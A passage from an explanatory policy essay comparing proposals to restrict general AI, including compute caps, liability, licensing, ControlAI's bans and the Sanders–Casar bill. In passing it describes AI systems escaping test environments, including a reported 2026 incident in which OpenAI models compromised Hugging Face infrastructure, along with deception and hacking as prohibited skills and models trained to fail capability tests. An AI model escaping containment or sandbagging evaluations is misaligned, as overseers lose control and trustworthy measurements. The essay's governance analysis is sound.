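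Aguirre would class a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable as "abnormally dangerous", as the law already does with explosives. Its developers would face strict liability, so a victim wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so the victim could claim the full amount from any company responsible. Executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

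A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. An agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the evidence. A developer could also qualify by using at most a tenth of the computing that the caps allow.

Courts can apply liability rules before regulators have written detailed standards, but a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Aguirre therefore adds licensing, with requirements that depend on how many of the three properties a system has:

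| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none | nothing | nothing |
| Strong in one | nothing | depends on risk and use |
| Strong in two | register with the national authority | approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | approval of a safety and security plan | safety case guaranteeing a limit on the risk, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
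| Over either computing cap | prohibited | prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its use. Aguirre makes an exception to the scheme for especially risky specialities. An expert virology system, for example, should probably face stricter rules than its place in the table suggests, even if it is narrow and passive.

### What ControlAI would prohibit

The campaign group ControlAI prefers outright bans to graduated restrictions. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. It would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of the environment they run in, and "unbounded" systems, whose abilities nobody can reliably predict. It would also keep general systems below superhuman level.

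Read literally, a ban on AI improving AI would cover some safety work, such as O'Brien and colleagues' use of a language model to help build their biology filter. ControlAI's draft bill for the UK, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is more precise. It would ban research in which an AI system influences the aims or methods of AI development without a person approving them at each important stage.

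The bill also lists four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Each counts only if the system can do it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, including filtering their training data. They would also have to look for other abilities that might transfer to a listed skill, which for hacking would surely include programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro's high hacking score suggests that a developer could follow the filtering rules and still produce a model that is good at hacking.

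ControlAI defines superintelligence by its power to defeat or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police, rather than by its breadth. A general assistant could therefore be legal if it lacked the prohibited skills, and some narrow systems might be illegal. Software that only designs AI chips could count as automated AI research if it chose the designs itself. A trading program that earned enough to rent its own servers might have the prohibited skill of acquiring money. The most serious offences carry a penalty of up to life in prison.

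### Defining generality

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban that does depend on breadth. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, define superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. (The other part of the definition covers systems able to disempower humanity.)

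This wording is difficult to apply to systems such as TabPFN, which fills in missing columns in tables from many fields. A court would call it narrow if it counted tasks, but broad if it counted domains.

A regulator could instead test each system on, for example, 100 tasks from different occupations and call it general if it reached expert level on 20. But the result would depend on whether translating French and translating German count as one task or two. A developer could also train its model to fail the test, or restrict it to banking questions beforehand. To counter this, the regulator would have to remove the restrictions and train the model further, which is presumably why Sanders and Casar include systems that somebody could easily modify.

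There are no agreed tests for many of the dangerous capabilities, including loss of control, AI that improves itself, and even hacking and weapons skills. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a proposed US framework for governing advanced AI, which would leave a government centre to develop the tests later, together with the companies it would be measuring.

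Computing power is much easier to measure, but it is a poor guide to breadth. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. A general language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a sixteenth of the level at which Aguirre would require a report, and less than a thousandth of the cap. But a company that used 100,000 H100s for four months to train a system on video would exceed the cap, even if the system could only drive.

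Distillation wouldn't necessarily keep a model under Aguirre's cap. If the 7-billion-parameter model had learned from a teacher that took 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, the teacher's computation would count toward the model's total and put it over the limit. But the regulator would need to know about the teacher, and a developer that secretly copied the outputs of a foreign company's model could leave that model's computation out of its report.

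The cap also gets weaker as training methods improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition which found that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved as fast, one that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need about 10²⁵ in five years (2.5⁵ ≈ 98). The regulator could keep lowering the cap, but the lower cap would cover more narrow systems.

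The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate either language or, from text, images or video. They make exceptions for models that meet these criteria but do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech. Combining training compute with a rough check of what a model does seems more workable than using either alone, though someone still has to judge the exceptions.

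### Three systems under each rule

A protein predictor, a driving system and a general coding agent show what each proposal would affect in practice:

| Rule | Protein predictor | Driving system | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's computing caps | far below | probably below | may be over or under |
| Aguirre's liability rules | ordinary liability | ordinary liability | strict liability |
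| Aguirre's licensing | no conditions on training | registration, safety case and audits | approval before training |
| ControlAI's draft bill | probably legal | probably legal | improving it may be an offence |
| Sanders–Casar bill | probably legal | probably legal | probably illegal |

AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, so no plausible cap on computing would affect it. A driving system as good as Waymo's would fall in the licensing tier for two properties, because it is autonomous and highly capable at its task. That tier seems appropriate, since a self-driving car can kill a pedestrian.

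Coding agents are the hardest systems to classify, because software can do almost anything and the skills needed to write it also help with hacking and AI research. A developer might claim that its coding agent is narrow because it only writes software. Aguirre defines a narrow system as one with a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks, and a coding agent would probably not meet that definition. A small agent could still avoid strict liability by using little computing power.

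Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a narrow system could also be illegal if it had a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these characteristics include the ability to help design chemical or biological weapons and the ability to deceive humans. The weapons criterion might cover the drug-discovery software that proposed nerve agents, and the deception criterion, read literally, would cover a poker program that bluffs.

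### Lost benefits, borders and existing models

The most obvious objection is that these laws would sacrifice some of AI's benefits. Sytsma's RAND model suggests that giving up autonomous general AI could mean much slower growth, and slower medical research would lead to more deaths. Aguirre replies in *Engineering the future* that scientists with good narrow tools could achieve most of what people hope for from AGI, and that humanity can build AGI later if it becomes safe. Some people could still die waiting for a cure, and Aguirre accepts that loss to avoid a possible catastrophe.

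Part of this defence relies on general models. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of strong growth without anything larger. Aguirre also imagines developers splitting a limited computing budget evenly between general training and training in one field. The resulting system would be superhuman in that field and have near-human general ability. These are good arguments for limiting how capable general AI becomes, but they don't show that people could do without it.

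A second difficulty is that a national law doesn't control what people do with AI in other countries. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports the government's view that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people elsewhere could still use or build it. One reply is a treaty, such as the one proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training, track AI chips and stop dangerous research, while people could keep using current beneficial applications.

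Tracking chips is easier than checking what people do with them. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, supports such a treaty but acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to distinguish harmless AI work from dangerous work. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, a review written for a policy competition, Giftson T (2025) concludes that ControlAI's plan needs stronger incentives for countries to sign.

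Open-weight models are harder still to control, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Aguirre would give them no exemption and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. These rules could stop a future release, but hardware controls would do little about models already released. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 3 terabytes and fits on about 38 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The smallest clusters that Aguirre would monitor closely are about 25 times that size.

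A law must also deal with general models already in use. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one precursor characteristic. The first one listed is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the bill's sponsors said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would outlaw existing products. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced the legislation on the day OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as AGI.

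Sponsors who didn't intend to ban current models could exempt them, but the exemption would give companies that had already built one a protected advantage over newcomers. Aguirre avoids some of this problem by proposing to license general systems below the caps instead of banning them.

### Halting the frontier, or rejecting the premise

Some people who fear superintelligence think that encouraging narrow AI would achieve little while a few companies keep building more capable general systems. A hospital that chooses a narrow tumour detector does nothing to slow those companies down. Abecassis, writing about the proposed treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says the institute wants governments to immediately halt all efforts to advance frontier general AI. MIRI expects everyone to die if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like current knowledge.

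The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to slow research enough to delay superintelligence until 2040. A delay could still help the narrow-systems strategy by giving developers time to find out whether they can reliably remove a general model's unwanted abilities.

Others think it isn't useful to plan for superintelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, whose effects depend on how quickly people and institutions adopt it. They would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents than restrict who can build powerful models. Their 2025 argument rests largely on adoption being slow, so the large gains in AI capability since then don't refute it on their own.

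If they are right, a limit on generality would have major drawbacks and prevent little harm, though testing a medical or driving system for its particular use would still make sense. If MIRI is right, those tests would be far too weak. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how likely a catastrophe is, and better definitions of generality can't settle it.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

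The Sanders–Casar bill, which Congress has not passed, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison. President Trump has taken the opposite position. Roll Call reports that he told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Casar now also wants a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI, and told an interviewer it might attract Republican votes. Such a law would restrict one capability, so a model that couldn't do AI research could still be general in every other way.

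In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on September 8. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, and that the government considers it the wrong approach. According to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Medical regulators similarly judge a device by its intended purpose.

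The EU has gone furthest towards regulating general AI as a category. Its AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose "systemic risk". Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office and the public.

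The United States, Britain and the EU have not adopted any rule that limits how many kinds of task an AI system can do. The EU uses generality to decide which developers have extra duties, but a developer that meets those duties can still make its next model more general.
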